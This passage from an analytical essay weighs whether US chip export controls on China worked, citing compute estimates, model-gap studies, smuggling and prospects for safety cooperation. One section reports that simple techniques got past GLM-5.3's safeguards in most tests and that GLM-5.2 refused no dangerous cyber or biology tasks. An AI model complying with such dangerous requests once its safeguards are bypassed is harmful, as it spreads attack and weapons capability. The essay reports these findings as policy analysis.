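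Order records from Chinese internet companies could distinguish between these explanations. The H20 was unavailable from April to July 2025 and then became legal again. If companies moved their orders to Huawei in April, before Beijing told them to, the controls probably caused the move. If they waited for Beijing's instructions, its policy probably mattered more. Chinese investment in older types of chip, which the United States mostly doesn't restrict, is another useful comparison. If it grew just as fast, the controls explain less of China's drive.

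### Has the drive succeeded?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 production will equal about 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, attribute this 25-fold gap to Huawei making about a quarter as many chips and its best chip having roughly a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

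Even this output depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers provided it in 2028, that share would rise only to about 11 percent.

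A single large site shows the same pattern. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs of cooling equipment to estimate the site's power capacity, and chip sales records to estimate which chips were inside. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Horinger is probably among the largest sites in China, but two others may match or slightly exceed it.

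China is doing better on some measures. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips are catching up in how fast they move data to and from memory, which matters a lot for running models on long texts. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Hart reports a government target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment. If the target counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese figures usually do, it equals the capacity of roughly 10 million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia will produce in 2026 alone.

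CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so by a rough estimate, Huawei's entire 2026 output would replace only about 29 percent of those three million chips. Even if the controls had caused all of that output, China's response would have offset a large part of their effect but not outweighed it. However, Nvidia might never have sold that many chips, and the estimate covers only one year. Factories built in response to the controls would keep producing, so the balance could be different in the 2030s.

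These figures don't show how China would have done without the controls. Low output could mean that the controls on machines and memory worked, or that Chinese factories were simply far behind. Epoch AI does identify specific ways the controls hold Huawei back. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the machines that print the densest circuits, and China probably won't have its own before 2030. To measure the controls' effect, researchers would need SMIC's records of how many working chips it gets from each type of machine, along with the orders for foreign machines that the controls blocked.

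### How far apart are the leading models?

China is much closer in AI models than in chips:

| Measure | Chinese example | Distance behind the United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip output in 2026 | Huawei | About 25 times less computing power than Nvidia |
| Large data centre, November 2026 | Horinger | About 14 times less than Colossus 2 |
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
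| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The figure for general ability comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. American companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka points out, so the real gap is probably longer.

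Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for somewhat older open models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests, so their different results don't mean that the gap widened again.

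One reason China has stayed so close to the United States in AI, despite having so few chips of its own, is that its developers have used many American ones. According to SemiAnalysis calculations reported by AIAIAI.FYI, restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, that would be roughly a million H100s. The chips that Chinese developers rent abroad come to about another million. Each source is therefore about as large as everything Huawei will make in 2026, although a stock of smuggled chips and a year's production are not strictly comparable.

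Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, adds the answers of American models as a third source, which Chinese companies have used to train their own models. Better algorithms also help, and chip export controls don't restrict them.

If smuggling and renting explain the small gap, the controls failed because developers got around them, not because they backfired. Developers who bought smuggled chips got what they would have bought legally, at a higher price. The advocates' hope of gaining time has also had little chance to come true, because the gap is only three months.

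The rule on rented chips offers an unusually good test because some Chinese labs trained mainly on rented chips abroad, while others had enough chips at home. If the labs that relied on rented chips fall further behind American models during 2027 and the others do not, the rule has slowed those labs down. Researchers would need to know which chips each lab used, and labs rarely publish this. They would also have to separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes. Parekh notes that American companies and officials moved against smuggling and the copying of models' answers in the same month.

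### Is the result more dangerous?

A Chinese model three months behind could still be more dangerous than an American one if its developer takes less care. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but others found similar weaknesses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the dangerous cyber and biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI.

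These findings support the view that Chinese open-weight models carry extra risk, but they don't show that chip controls caused that risk. Chinese companies released open models before the controls, and so did Meta in the United States. The controls could plausibly have contributed, because a company that lacks the chips to serve many customers itself has more reason to publish its model and let others run it. Internal plans from Z.ai or its competitors could show whether a lack of chips influenced their decisions. Without such evidence, the third premise is the weakest of the three.

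The controls could also reduce the danger by limiting how many copies of a powerful model a Chinese developer can run. This limit matters most for systems that do their own research, because the number of chips may determine how fast they improve.

### Willingness to cooperate on safety

China's chip output and the quality of its models are little evidence of whether its government would agree to limit AI. The security dilemma is a reason to expect export controls to make it less willing, since Chinese leaders may see any American talk of safety as an excuse to hold their country back. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions.

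The talks still took place a year and a half after the first controls. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two weeks later, the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. The agreement shows that the earlier controls had not made cooperation impossible, but it was an easy promise to make and doesn't show what China might have offered if relations had been friendlier.

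Not all Chinese developers have resisted caution. In August 2026, Z.ai temporarily held back the weights of GLM-5.3. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay (quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). However, Anthropic found weak safeguards in the released model, so the delay is only limited evidence of caution.

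Controls might even help negotiations, because Washington could offer to relax them in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. In late 2025 the two governments traded concessions on technology and minerals, and the H200 decision followed soon after their summit, but neither required China to limit dangerous AI. Relaxing a control for 25 percent of the revenue also makes it less useful in bargaining, since China can wait for a commercial deal.

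The best evidence on whether the chip controls affected cooperation would be records of what Chinese officials proposed or refused before and after each American step. A drop in contacts on AI safety would point to the controls only if contacts on unrelated subjects, such as military accidents at sea, did not also drop. Otherwise, it might reflect disputes over Taiwan or tariffs, or the general state of relations. Relaxations are as informative as new restrictions. If the controls were keeping China from cooperating, its officials should have become more willing to cooperate after the United States reopened H20 and H200 sales.
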